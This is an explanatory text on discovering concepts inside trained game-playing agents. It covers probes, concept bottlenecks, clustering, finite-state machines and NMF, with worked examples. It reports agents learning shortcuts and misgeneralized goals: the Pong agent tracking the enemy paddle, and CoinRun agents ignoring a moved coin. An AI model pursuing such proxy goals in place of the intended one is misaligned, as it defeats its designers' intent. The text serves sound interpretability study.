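# Discovering concepts inside trained agents instead of specifying them in advance

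## Why a concept list chosen in advance limits what it can show

Concept-based explanation is a branch of interpretability research, which studies why trained neural networks produce the outputs they do. Here it is applied to agents, which are programs that act over many steps, such as game players or robot controllers. It explains an agent's actions using properties that a person can recognise, for example that the agent turned left because an enemy was nearby. Researchers often write down a list of properties first and then measure how well it accounts for the agent's actions. Others try to find the properties in the agent's internal activity, mainly because lists written beforehand have a weakness that shows up even in a game as simple as Pong.

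### Policies, activations and concepts

An agent chooses its actions with a policy network, a neural network that turns the agent's observations into actions. In an Atari game, the observation is a few consecutive video frames and the output is a probability for each joystick move. The network learns how to choose through training instead of following hand-written rules. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays and collects rewards such as points, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In imitation learning, the algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's actions match a demonstrator's.

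As the network turns frames into a joystick move, each layer produces a vector of unlabeled numbers, called its activations. A concept is a property of a situation or plan, such as "enemy nearby", that someone uses to explain an action. A concept vocabulary is the full set of concepts an explanation can use.

One way to connect activations to concepts is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a concept that people have labelled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, gives the linear form as

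$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$, training fits $W$ and $b$ to labelled examples, and $g$ turns the resulting score into a prediction. High accuracy means that the layer carries information about the concept. Low accuracy means that the information is missing, or that the probe is too simple to read it. The best-known use on a game player is in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), whose authors found many human chess concepts in the activations of AlphaZero, a program that had learned only by playing itself.

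A concept bottleneck is a layer inside an agent that makes it compute values for a list of concepts and choose its action from those values. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) put such a layer into the policies of robots that defend a goal in a game of tag. The listed concepts included which attacker to pursue, whether that attacker was within tagging range, and which strategy the attacking team was following. The design assumes that the listed concepts are enough to choose an action. Zabounidis and colleagues call this a strict assumption in practice, so they offer an optional "residual" layer that carries information the concepts don't capture. They expect the policy to become less interpretable as this layer grows, though they did not measure that.

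A decision-tree policy makes the last step readable too. It is a chain of threshold questions ("is the flag more than 15 pixels away?") in which each answer leads to another question or to an action, so a person can follow the path behind any move. Networks are easier to train than trees, so researchers often train a small network, then fit a tree that copies its choices. They call this step distillation.

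### The Pong shortcut

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined bottlenecks with a decision tree in agents they named SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). A SCoBot computes its action in stages:

$$s_t \xrightarrow{\;\omega\;} \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\;\mu\;} \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} a_t.$$

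The object detector $\omega$ turns the recent frames $s_t$ into a set of objects $\Omega_t$, each with a class (player, enemy, ball), a current and previous position, a size, a colour and an orientation. In the experiments, OCAtari did this almost perfectly by reading the game's memory. The relation extractor $\mu$ then applies a fixed set of functions to objects and combinations of objects: distance along each axis, Euclidean distance, speed, velocity, colour name and a few others. The action selector $\rho$ receives only the resulting numbers $\Gamma_t$. The researchers train it as a small network for 20 million frames, then distil it into a tree.

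SCoBots showed no sign of a problem in their scores on nine Atari games. They did about as well as conventional deep agents trained on pixels, and better on some games. In Pong they averaged 17.2 points, compared with 16.4 for the deep agents and 14.6 for a human reference player.

In Pong, each player uses a paddle to try to hit the ball past the other. The path that Delfosse and colleagues followed through the decision tree depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the enemy's, and hardly on the ball's position, even though one would expect the agent to place its paddle according to the ball.

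This happened because the enemy's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay, so its height nearly matches the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a Pearson correlation of 99.6% and a Spearman (rank) correlation of 99.5%. The ball also flickers on screen, which they think made the enemy's paddle the more reliable signal. The agent had learned a shortcut, a cue that earns reward in training but doesn't reliably lead to the intended goal elsewhere. Researchers had seen the same kind of failure in the platform game CoinRun, where agents ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

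The researchers checked their reading of the tree by changing the game. In the NoEnemy variant, the opponent still plays but is invisible. SCoBots and deep agents trained on ordinary Pong both fell to the level of random play. The LazyEnemy variant freezes the opponent after it returns the ball, which breaks the link between the two heights just when the agent needs it.

Importance maps, the standard diagnostic for pixel-based agents, would have missed this. They highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision, but they don't show which relation between the objects drives the move. On the deep Pong agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would conclude that the agent was taking everything relevant into account. The maps correctly highlighted the enemy's paddle, but a viewer could take that to mean the agent was aiming the ball past it.

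Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by removing ("pruning") the enemy from the objects available to the agent. SCoBots trained this way scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong and could also play NoEnemy, by returning steep shots that the enemy has trouble catching. An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the enemy.

The tree is direct evidence only about SCoBots. The evidence for a shortcut in the deep agents is that their performance collapses once the enemy disappears. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that altering the environment is the only way to expose such a shortcut in a black-box agent. That may be too strong as a general claim, but it fits the Pong case, where the tree suggested a shortcut and altering the game confirmed it.

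### What the list had to contain

The suspicion could arise because the list already included the enemy's paddle, its position, and a function for vertical distance. The tree could therefore split on the vertical distance between player and enemy.

Delfosse and colleagues had not suspected the enemy beforehand, so a list written in advance can still surprise its author. I think it helps to see where the surprise came from. <br>

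## Clustering an agent's activations into groups of states

Clustering starts with the agent's activations instead of a predefined list of properties. It groups the states the agent passes through by how similar their activations are, and a person then looks at each group to see what its states have in common. The method relies on the assumption that if a network handles two situations in the same way, it probably represents them similarly too.

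### Mapping the states of an Atari agent

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, applied the idea to agents playing Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate how much future reward each action will bring and take the action with the highest estimate. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Let the trained agent play, and save one layer's activations for every state. Zahavy and colleagues saved the 512 activations of the last hidden layer for each of 120,000 states, along with the game frames.
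2. Reduce the number of dimensions. They went from 512 to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then to two or three with t-SNE, which lays the states out on a map so that those with similar activations end up close together.
3. Divide the map into groups, by eye or with an algorithm.
4. Look at the frames in each group and describe what they share.
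5. Count how often play passes from one group to another, and draw the common transitions as arrows.

Zahavy and colleagues first grouped the states by eye. To help, they wrote features by hand for each game, such as the ball's direction in Breakout or the oxygen level in Seaquest, and coloured the map by them. These features were concepts specified in advance, so the colouring could only show differences in those features. A viewer could still notice other differences by clicking on any point to see its frame.

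In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around above them. Three groups of states covered the digging, and the agent left them only once the tunnel was open. Another group contained states in which a bug in the game emulator had let the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. The hand-written tunnel feature required a clear column, so it would have missed these states. The agent valued them about as highly as states with a finished tunnel.

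Finding a group of states that share a feature does not show that the agent has learned what the feature is for. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. The map separated states with a collected diver from the rest, but the agent's reward estimates did not rise when it had a diver, and it sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies.

### Finding groups with k-means

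Zahavy and colleagues also automated the grouping, using a version of k-means. The user of k-means picks a number of groups $K$, and the algorithm looks for $K$ centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ that make

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j} \|x_i - \mu_j\|^2$$

as small as possible, where $x_i$ is the vector for state $i$. It assigns each state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its states, and repeats until nothing changes.

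Suppose a submarine agent has a layer with two activations. The first is 4 when oxygen is low and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 when an enemy is near and 0 otherwise. Take four states, A = (0, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (4, 0) and D = (4, 1), and let $K = 2$.

The centres start at A and D. B has a squared distance of 1 from A and 16 from D, so it joins A's group, and C joins D's group in the same way. The centres then move to (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5), and no state switches groups. Each state is now at a squared distance of 0.25 from its centre, so $J = 1$. The groups are "oxygen fine" and "oxygen low".

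If the centres start at A and B instead, C joins A, because its squared distance is 16 to A and 17 to B, and D joins B. The centres move to (2, 0) and (2, 1), and again no state changes group. The groups are now "no enemy" and "enemy near", with $J = 16$. The algorithm has stopped at a worse solution, which is why people run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

But which grouping is best depends on the units of the activations. If we divide the first activation by 8, the oxygen grouping still has $J = 1$, while the enemy grouping has $J = 0.25$. The enemy grouping is now better by the k-means objective, even though the states are the same.

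For the Atari agents, Zahavy and colleagues ran k-means on the t-SNE coordinates and the agent's reward estimate, all scaled to the same variance. They also changed the assignment step to compare each centre with a window of consecutive states instead of a single state, which discourages groups that the agent enters and leaves in quick succession. They tried different window sizes and between 15 and 25 groups ($K$), and chose among the results using four criteria, including $J$ and how rarely play left a group. None of 10,000 models built from random groups scored better on all four. They kept $K$ in this range because larger models were too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple. That is a sensible reason, but it is about ease of analysis, and the agent may not distinguish about twenty kinds of situation.

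A t-SNE map is also built from one agent's activations, which makes it hard to compare agents. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) raises this problem and offers maps built from the game's memory, which has the same format for every agent. These maps show where agents go in the game, but not how their networks represent it.

### Finite-state machines from agents with memory

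Some agents use a recurrent network, which carries a vector of activations from one time step to the next as memory. The same frame can therefore lead to different actions, depending on what came before. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) turned such agents into finite-state machines in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. These machines are diagrams with a limited number of memory states, each labelled with an action, and arrows that give the next state for each kind of observation.

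Koul and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and then rebuilds it, on the agent's memory vectors, and another on its processed observations. Every unit of the compressed code had to be −1, 0 or 1, so all vectors with the same code formed one group. They inserted both autoencoders into the agent, retrained it where its performance had dropped, and recorded which groups followed which. A standard algorithm then merged states that could be swapped without changing the agent's actions.

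Because the agent runs with the groups in place, its score shows how much information they lose. Pong, Freeway and Bowling agents kept their full scores. A Breakout agent's score fell from 773 to around 400 because, once quantised, it failed to press the fire button after clearing the first screen, a situation that was rare in the data. Koul and colleagues also tried artificial tasks where they knew the correct machine, and recovered it exactly in 11 of 12 configurations.

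The Pong machine shrank from 373 states to three, one per action. The next state depended only on the current observation, so this agent needed no memory. The Bowling machine had only one kind of observation, meaning the agent ignored the screen and played out a sequence of moves, which would not be obvious from watching it play. Koul and colleagues left the meaning of the individual states for later work.

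Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that the small machines made this hard. The merging step preserves actions without regard to meaning, so it put frames that look unrelated to a person in the same state. They went back to the large machines and simplified only the drawing, for example by collapsing an unbranched chain of states into one arrow. This left the decision points, where the observation affects what happens next.

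Danesh and colleagues' Pong machine had one decision point, reached once per round, that led into one of three loops. The agent had learned separate routines for odd and even rounds, in which the ball starts in very slightly different places. An importance map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which looks like sound strategy, but the frames on either side of the choice were almost identical. When they deleted all but one branch, the agent still scored a perfect 21.

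They repeated this pruning on agents for seven Atari games. All seven agents could play a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen or losing points, because these versions of the games are deterministic and the same actions always produce the same game. In a lunar-landing task with randomness, pruning left around 200 decision points, and in randomised Atari games the machines were too sprawling to analyse.

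For Pong, Koul and colleagues got a machine that needs no memory and Danesh and colleagues got one that needs no observations, yet both win every point. Each machine shows one way of playing perfect Pong that is close to what the network does. A perfect score therefore doesn't establish that the machine describes how the original agent chooses its moves.

### Building the groups into training

It is also possible to form the groups while the agent learns. Vector quantisation does this with a codebook, a list of $K$ learned vectors. The network computes an activation vector $z = E(x)$ for input $x$, finds the nearest codebook vector $e_k$, and passes on $e_k$ in place of $z$. In the original design, the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a decoder $D$ then rebuilds the input, and training minimises

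$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - D(e_k)\|^2 + \|\mathrm{sg}[z] - e_k\|^2 + \beta\,\|z - \mathrm{sg}[e_k]\|^2.$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ holds a quantity fixed when gradients are computed. The first term encourages accurate reconstruction. The second moves the codebook vector towards the activations, and the third, weighted by $\beta$, moves the activations towards the codebook vector.

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Vector Quantized Encoding*, replaced the rebuilding task with predicting the policy's most likely action from the codebook vector alone. They tested this in CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. They gave the agent eight codebook vectors for two actions, reasoning that a slight tilt and a steep tilt call for the same push but lead to different futures. The agent used only some of the eight. It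 also coped better with noisy observations than an ordinary agent. At the highest noise level, the ordinary agent averaged 283 points out of 500, the agent with the codebook averaged 343, and one with an extra penalty that kept the codebook vectors apart averaged 440.

The groups were very tight, partly because the third term of the loss pulls activations together and the prediction task sorts them by action. They are therefore weak evidence that an ordinary agent groups its states in the same way.

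The same researchers avoided some of this in their next design. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, added a module that reduces the dimension of the agent's features and clusters the result during training. From the VQ-VAE loss they kept only the term that moves the codebook vectors. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the nearest one by

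$$e_k \leftarrow e_k + 2\eta\,(z - e_k).$$

The codebook vector moves from $e_k = (0, 0)$ to (0, 0.1) when $z = (0, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.05$. Zhang and colleagues prove that this update is k-means run one state at a time. The term does not change the activations.

Zhang and colleagues had two complaints about earlier maps. First, t-SNE is unstable, so a map can change from run to run, and someone still has to look through many frames by hand to interpret it. Second, the groups may only reflect similar pixels, because Atari games repeat much the same screens and states that mean the same thing usually look the same too. The researchers used Procgen, a collection of games that generate new levels with varied layouts and backgrounds, where states that mean the same thing more often look different.

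The researchers tried 4, 8 and 12 groups, had 15 people rate the results, and compared trained networks with untrained ones. The results of that comparison were mixed. In the game Ninja, play moved between groups at almost the same rate whether or not the network had been trained. Consecutive frames look alike, so even an untrained network's activations for them will tend to fall in the same group. Long stays in one group are therefore weak evidence of what an agent has learned.

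The groups turned up cues that one might not have guessed. In Ninja, where the player has to reach a mushroom, they suggested that the agent used a wall as its cue. In Jumper, where the player looks for a carrot with the help of an on-screen radar, they suggested that it used the radar. These cues resemble the Pong agent's reliance on the enemy's paddle, except that nobody had to list walls or radars in advance. Zhang and colleagues published a later version of the work at the NeurIPS conference as *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2025).

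### Grouping stretches of behaviour

A behaviour such as retreating to refuel takes many steps, and a single state may not show it. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) therefore clusters sequences of states and actions. Earlier methods traced an agent's decision back to whole recorded episodes, but one episode can contain several behaviours.

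Their network reads a sequence, assigns codebook vectors to it and predicts the states that follow. It tends to give slightly different codes to the same behaviour, so a second stage joins codes into larger groups. It links codes $c_i$ and $c_j$ with the weight

$$w_{ij} = \mathrm{Count}(c_i \to c_j) + \lambda\,\|c_i - c_j\|^2,$$

where the count is the normalised frequency with which one follows the other, and then cuts the resulting graph where the links are weak. Rishav and colleagues intend the second term to keep similar codes together. As printed it does the opposite, since codes that are further apart get a stronger link, so either the formula has a slip or the method doesn't work for the stated reason.

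In Seaquest, this produced ten groups. Several have clear names, such as "filling oxygen" and "moving left". Three are labelled "exploration variety" and one "transition stage", which could fit almost anything. Rishav and colleagues attribute the many exploration groups to the data, which came from half-trained agents that still often moved at random. They tuned $\lambda$ until people could interpret the groups, so the groups' readability is poor evidence for the method. Because the input is recorded behaviour, the groups describe what the agents did and do not directly describe the policy network.

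*InfoCon* (Liu, Luo and Yang, 2024) split demonstrations of robot tasks in a similar way, but with stricter criteria. Each codebook vector had to help predict how its segment would end, distinguish states inside the segment from those outside it, and inform the next action. Robot policies trained with these segments did about as well as those trained with segments marked by people, so the segments are useful even if no one can name them.

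### Where the designer's choices enter

Clustering forms groups without a list of concepts specified in advance, which can be useful, as the emulator bug in Breakout shows. The designer's assumptions can still enter through the data, the form the groups may take, their names, and the checks on those names.

The effect of the data is the easiest of these to miss. A situation the agent rarely meets will have few states and probably no group of its own. The Seaquest agent never explored the bottom of the screen, so its map could not show how the network would respond there. The choice of layer also affects the groups. Zahavy and colleagues used the last hidden layer, which feeds directly into the agent's estimates for each action. An earlier layer might well group the same states by how they look.

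The most serious restriction is that each state belongs to exactly one group, although several concepts usually apply to it at once. In the submarine example, two groups could capture oxygen or enemies but not both. With $K = 4$, every combination gets its own group, but "enemy near" is then split across two groups. Ten independent yes-or-no concepts would need $2^{10} = 1024$ groups. With only 20 groups, k-means has to merge most of the combinations, and which ones it merges depends on the scale of the activations and the starting point. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by letting several features be active in the same state.

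States can also be grouped by something other than the distance between their activations. Gomez, Quijano and Giraldo (2020), in *Learning Transferable Concepts in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put two states under the same concept if policies trained on several tasks act alike in both. They compare this to learning which rental cars are electric. The difference doesn't affect the best route on a short trip, but it determines where to refuel on a long one. Grouping states by behavior ties concepts to what the agent does, which seems closer to what an explanation needs. But the groups then depend on the set of tasks, which someone has to choose.

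Naming the groups brings in more of the designer's concepts. k-means outputs a set of frames, and a person labels them "low oxygen" when "flickering bar at the bottom of the screen" might fit equally well. Both labels can fit the same frames in Seaquest because the bar flickers when oxygen runs low, and Zahavy and colleagues found groups that had both properties.

To check the groups, most of this work relies on people finding them sensible. Ratings like those Zhang and colleagues collected can show that viewers recognise something in a group, but viewers would also have recognised a ball and two paddles in the Pong agent's importance map. The pruning by Danesh and colleagues is a better check, because they changed the agent's decisions and measured its score over whole games. The pruning showed that the difference between odd and even rounds was present in the network but did not affect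 how well the agent played.

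## Matrix factorisation and the CoinRun agent's coin feature

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) represents each activation vector as a sum of features, so unlike clustering, it lets several features be present in the same state. In 2020 Jacob Hilton and colleagues applied it to an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin in the platform game CoinRun, and found a feature for the coin. When other researchers later moved the coin, the same agent ran past it.

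### How NMF works

NMF starts from a matrix $V$ in which each row is one activation vector. The entries have to be zero or positive, which holds for many networks because their layers replace negative values with zero. An algorithm then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to $V$:

$$V \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\quad H \ge 0.$$

Each row of $H$ is a feature, and each row of $W$ gives the strength of every feature in one activation vector. The user picks the number of features, and the algorithm adjusts $W$ and $H$ to reduce the squared error $\|V - WH\|^2$.

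Suppose a layer has three activations and $V$ holds their values at four places on the screen. Two features reproduce it exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\\2&2&3\\4&2&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the feature (2, 1, 0) responds to buzzsaws and (0, 1, 3) to coins, then the third place has both, and the fourth has a buzzsaw at double strength. With two groups, k-means would have to assign the third place to either buzzsaws or coins, because it amounts to a factorisation in which every row of $W$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Principal component analysis can mix features, but it also lets them be negative and cancel each other, which makes each one harder to interpret.

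Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed a simple way to find the two matrices. It multiplies each entry of $H$ by a correction,

$$H_{aj} \leftarrow H_{aj}\,\frac{(W^\top V)_{aj}}{(W^\top W H)_{aj}},$$

then does the same for $W$, and repeats. If $W$ already has the values above and every entry of $H$ starts at 1, one step turns the first feature into (1.71, 1, 0.43) and the second into (0.67, 1, 2), so both are on their way to the right answer. No entry can become negative, since the corrections never are. Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises from one step to the next. Like k-means, though, the procedure can stop at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

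NMF is appealing because features that can only be added together often look like parts of a whole. On one collection of face photographs, it produced noses and mouths, while clustering produced whole faces. But on a different collection, according to *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, the NMF features covered the whole face. Some matrices also have several quite different factorisations, the subject of *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016).

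### Finding the coin

In CoinRun the player starts on the left, dodges buzzsaws and enemies, and finishes by touching a coin at the far right. The game generates each level from scratch. The agent that Hilton and colleagues trained had no memory and saw one 64-by-64 image at a time, with its speed painted into the top left corner as two grey squares. Its network produced a policy, which is a probability for each of nine actions, and a value estimate, which is a prediction of future reward. The training algorithm uses the value estimate to judge how well actions turned out. Because the coin gives the only reward, the value estimate in effect estimates the agent's chance of finishing the level, with a small discount for delay.

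Hilton and colleagues studied the third of five convolutional layers, which computes the same set of 32 activations, called channels, at every position of a grid laid over the image. They sampled a few thousand observations from the agent's play and made each grid position in each observation a row of $V$, with the channels as columns. NMF therefore received no information about where on the screen a row came from.

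To see what each feature responded to, the researchers looked at the image patches where it was strongest and wrote a label by hand. The labels for the 16 features included a coin, a buzzsaw, a step and several platform ends. Others were less clear-cut, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and one ended in a question mark. The researchers had also tried generating images that would activate a feature as strongly as possible. This works well on networks trained to classify photographs, but for this agent it produced only clouds of colour.

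A feature can respond strongly to something that makes no difference to what the network outputs. Hilton and colleagues therefore also applied NMF to attributions, which measure how much each activation contributes to an output, in this case the value estimate. They used a method called integrated gradients. If $a$ is the layer's activation vector and $F$ is the rest of the network, from that layer to the value estimate, the attribution is

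$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha\right)\odot a,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The integral averages the sensitivity of the value estimate as the activations grow from zero to their actual size, and the entries of the result add up to $F(a) - F(0)$.

A small example shows why the averaging matters. Let $F(a_1, a_2) = a_1 a_2$ and $a = (2, 3)$, so the output is 6. Multiplying each activation by the sensitivity at $a$ gives 6 and 6, which add up to twice the output. Averaging the sensitivity along the path first gives 3 and 3, which add up to the output.

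Attributions can be negative, which NMF doesn't allow, so Hilton and colleagues separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows. The four resulting features corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mix of the agent and enemies moving right. These cover most of what a player has to watch. Coins usually had positive attribution and enemies negative, as expected.

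Most of the features lay close to a single channel, so NMF mainly selected the channels worth looking at. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) similarly reports that, in a puzzle-playing agent, every interpretable feature from a more elaborate discovery method already existed in one channel. Weighting by effect on the output is also still used. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) looks for the parts of the screen that matter to a learned representation by weighting reconstruction errors more heavily where the representation is sensitive. It finds keys, doors, skulls and laser gates.

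### Mistaken coins and blinded agents

Hilton and colleagues laid the coloured features over recordings of play and used them to work out why the agent sometimes failed. In one case, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it drifted too far right, and the buzzsaw came back into view too late for it to avoid.

They also searched for moments when the outcome of an action differed sharply from the value estimate. In one case, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. This false coin was next to a wall, which looks more significant now than it did then. In another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent itself, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. Neither error lasted long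 enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

These cases are hand-picked, so Hilton and colleagues also ran a test with numbers. They removed a feature $v$ from the agent by editing the weights of the next layer, so that it would receive $Pa$ in place of $a$, with

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\|v\|^2}.$$

In the worked example, if $v$ is the buzzsaw feature (2, 1, 0), the place with only a coin and the place with a coin and a buzzsaw both become (−0.4, 0.8, 3). The buzzsaw no longer makes any difference, but the coin's pattern has shifted a little because the two features share an activation.

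Each agent then played 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that it failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

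The edits had their intended effects and almost no others. Deaths from enemies moving right rose somewhat in the third row, but enemies can turn round. These results are much better evidence than a person's impression of some image patches, because the edits changed the agent's behaviour over whole levels as predicted.

Removing the feature only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws, as the last row shows. It raised the failure rate by about 12 percentage points, while making buzzsaws invisible raised it by about 32. The network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws that the factorisation did not capture. By repeating the edit, Hilton and colleagues reached about 50% blindness at most before the agent's other abilities suffered.

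The researchers blinded the agent to buzzsaws and to enemies, but not to the coin. If a coin-blind agent had still finished levels at the usual rate, that would have suggested that it didn't need the coin. It would not have proved this, since the agent might have had a second way to detect coins.

### The diversity hypothesis

Features were readable in the third layer and much harder to read elsewhere. That layer locates objects, and CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects from level to level. Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis to connect these facts: readable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level. An agent can memorise a few game levels, but when it sees many, it has to learn what a buzzsaw looks like anywhere.

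Results from an agent trained on 100 fixed levels were consistent with this explanation. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if it had memorised how many steps remained, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. Hilton and colleagues then trained two agents for each of seven training set sizes, and two researchers independently judged how many of each agent's features made sense.

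| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (mean of two agents) | Interpretable features (mean of four ratings) | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

The trend is large, but the measurements are rough. At 100 levels, one researcher could interpret 52.5% of one agent's features, while the other could interpret only 8.75% of the same features. The researchers did not know the number of levels when rating, but they could partly guess it from how smooth the value estimate was. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which biases the result towards that trend. Hilton and colleagues point out these flaws and call the hypothesis highly unproven.

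Another problem with the scoring is that the raters compared the features with their own idea of how to play CoinRun. A feature got credit for responding consistently to the same objects, and also for having an attribution that made sense, which meant, for example, that background objects should not matter. A coin feature with a positive attribution easily meets the second criterion, regardless of how the agent responds to coins.

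### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents avoided obstacles as well as before, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The team also tested the model that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it behaved the same way, collecting the coin only when it happened to run into it.

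Agents often get the moved coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training got it in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The gap may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an independent replication of the original failure.

The diversity of the levels had not prevented this. CoinRun varies the layout of every level, but it never varied the coin's position relative to the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more often. In the replication, spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. So even if the diversity hypothesis is right about when features become readable, readable features may not show which of two cues the agent follows.

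### Two cues that always occur together

During training, a coin always came with the wall at the end of the level. Suppose the value estimate depends on the two like this:

$$v = v_0 + a\,c + b\,e,$$

where $c$ is 1 if a coin is in view and $e$ is 1 if the end wall is. As long as $c = e$, only the sum $a + b$ matters. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points at the end of a level, then $a = 1, b = 1$ does the job, and so does $a = 3, b = -1$ or $a = 0, b = 2$. Training has no reason to prefer any of them. With a coin in the middle of the level, they predict rises of 1, 3 and 0 points.

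Hilton and colleagues had noticed this. They used the first two of these splits to explain why some attributions had a surprising sign. They gave coins and long walls as their example of things that always appear together, but did not test the agent with the two separated.

Attribution gives some evidence about the split, since it comes from inside the network. The positive attribution for coins showed that the coin feature added to the value estimate in ordinary levels. But the network isn't linear, and its coin detector had only ever needed to work beside a wall. When the team that moved the coin reran the factorisation on the altered levels, no single feature represented coins. Several features combined coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and the coin generally no longer got positive attribution.

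Hilton replied that this comparison mixed up two changes, because the team had used the altered levels both to choose the features and to compute the attributions. A coin feature could still have had some effect on those levels but been too weak for NMF to select. Weak features drop out easily because if a feature's attributions shrink to a third of their size, leaving it out adds only a ninth as much squared error. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their attributions on the altered ones. If a feature's attribution had fallen, one could also check whether the feature was responding less or the later layers were using it less. Hilton also noticed that the altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the grey speed squares, so they were less familiar to the published model than the team had realised.

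These objections concern what happened to the coin feature. They don't show that the coin explains the agent's behaviour, and Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues got a clearer result by examining the value estimate directly instead of features. They compared 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They tested their own agent, so the coin feature in the published model may still have affected that model's value estimate.

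Even then it would not have explained the agent's moves. After training, the agent chooses actions using only its policy, not its value estimate. The two outputs share most of a network but can rely on different cues. Langosco and colleagues showed this by letting the agent pass through the end wall. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by it should have stayed there, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases. Its policy seems to have learned "move right", while its value estimate had learned something closer to "reach the wall". Hilton and colleagues found their features using attributions to the value estimate, so those features describe what the network associated with reward and only indirectly explain why the agent jumped or ran.

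The same ambiguity appears in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Someone inspecting image patches from the training mazes would surely have called the relevant feature "yellow line", and the patches could not have shown that colour mattered more than shape.

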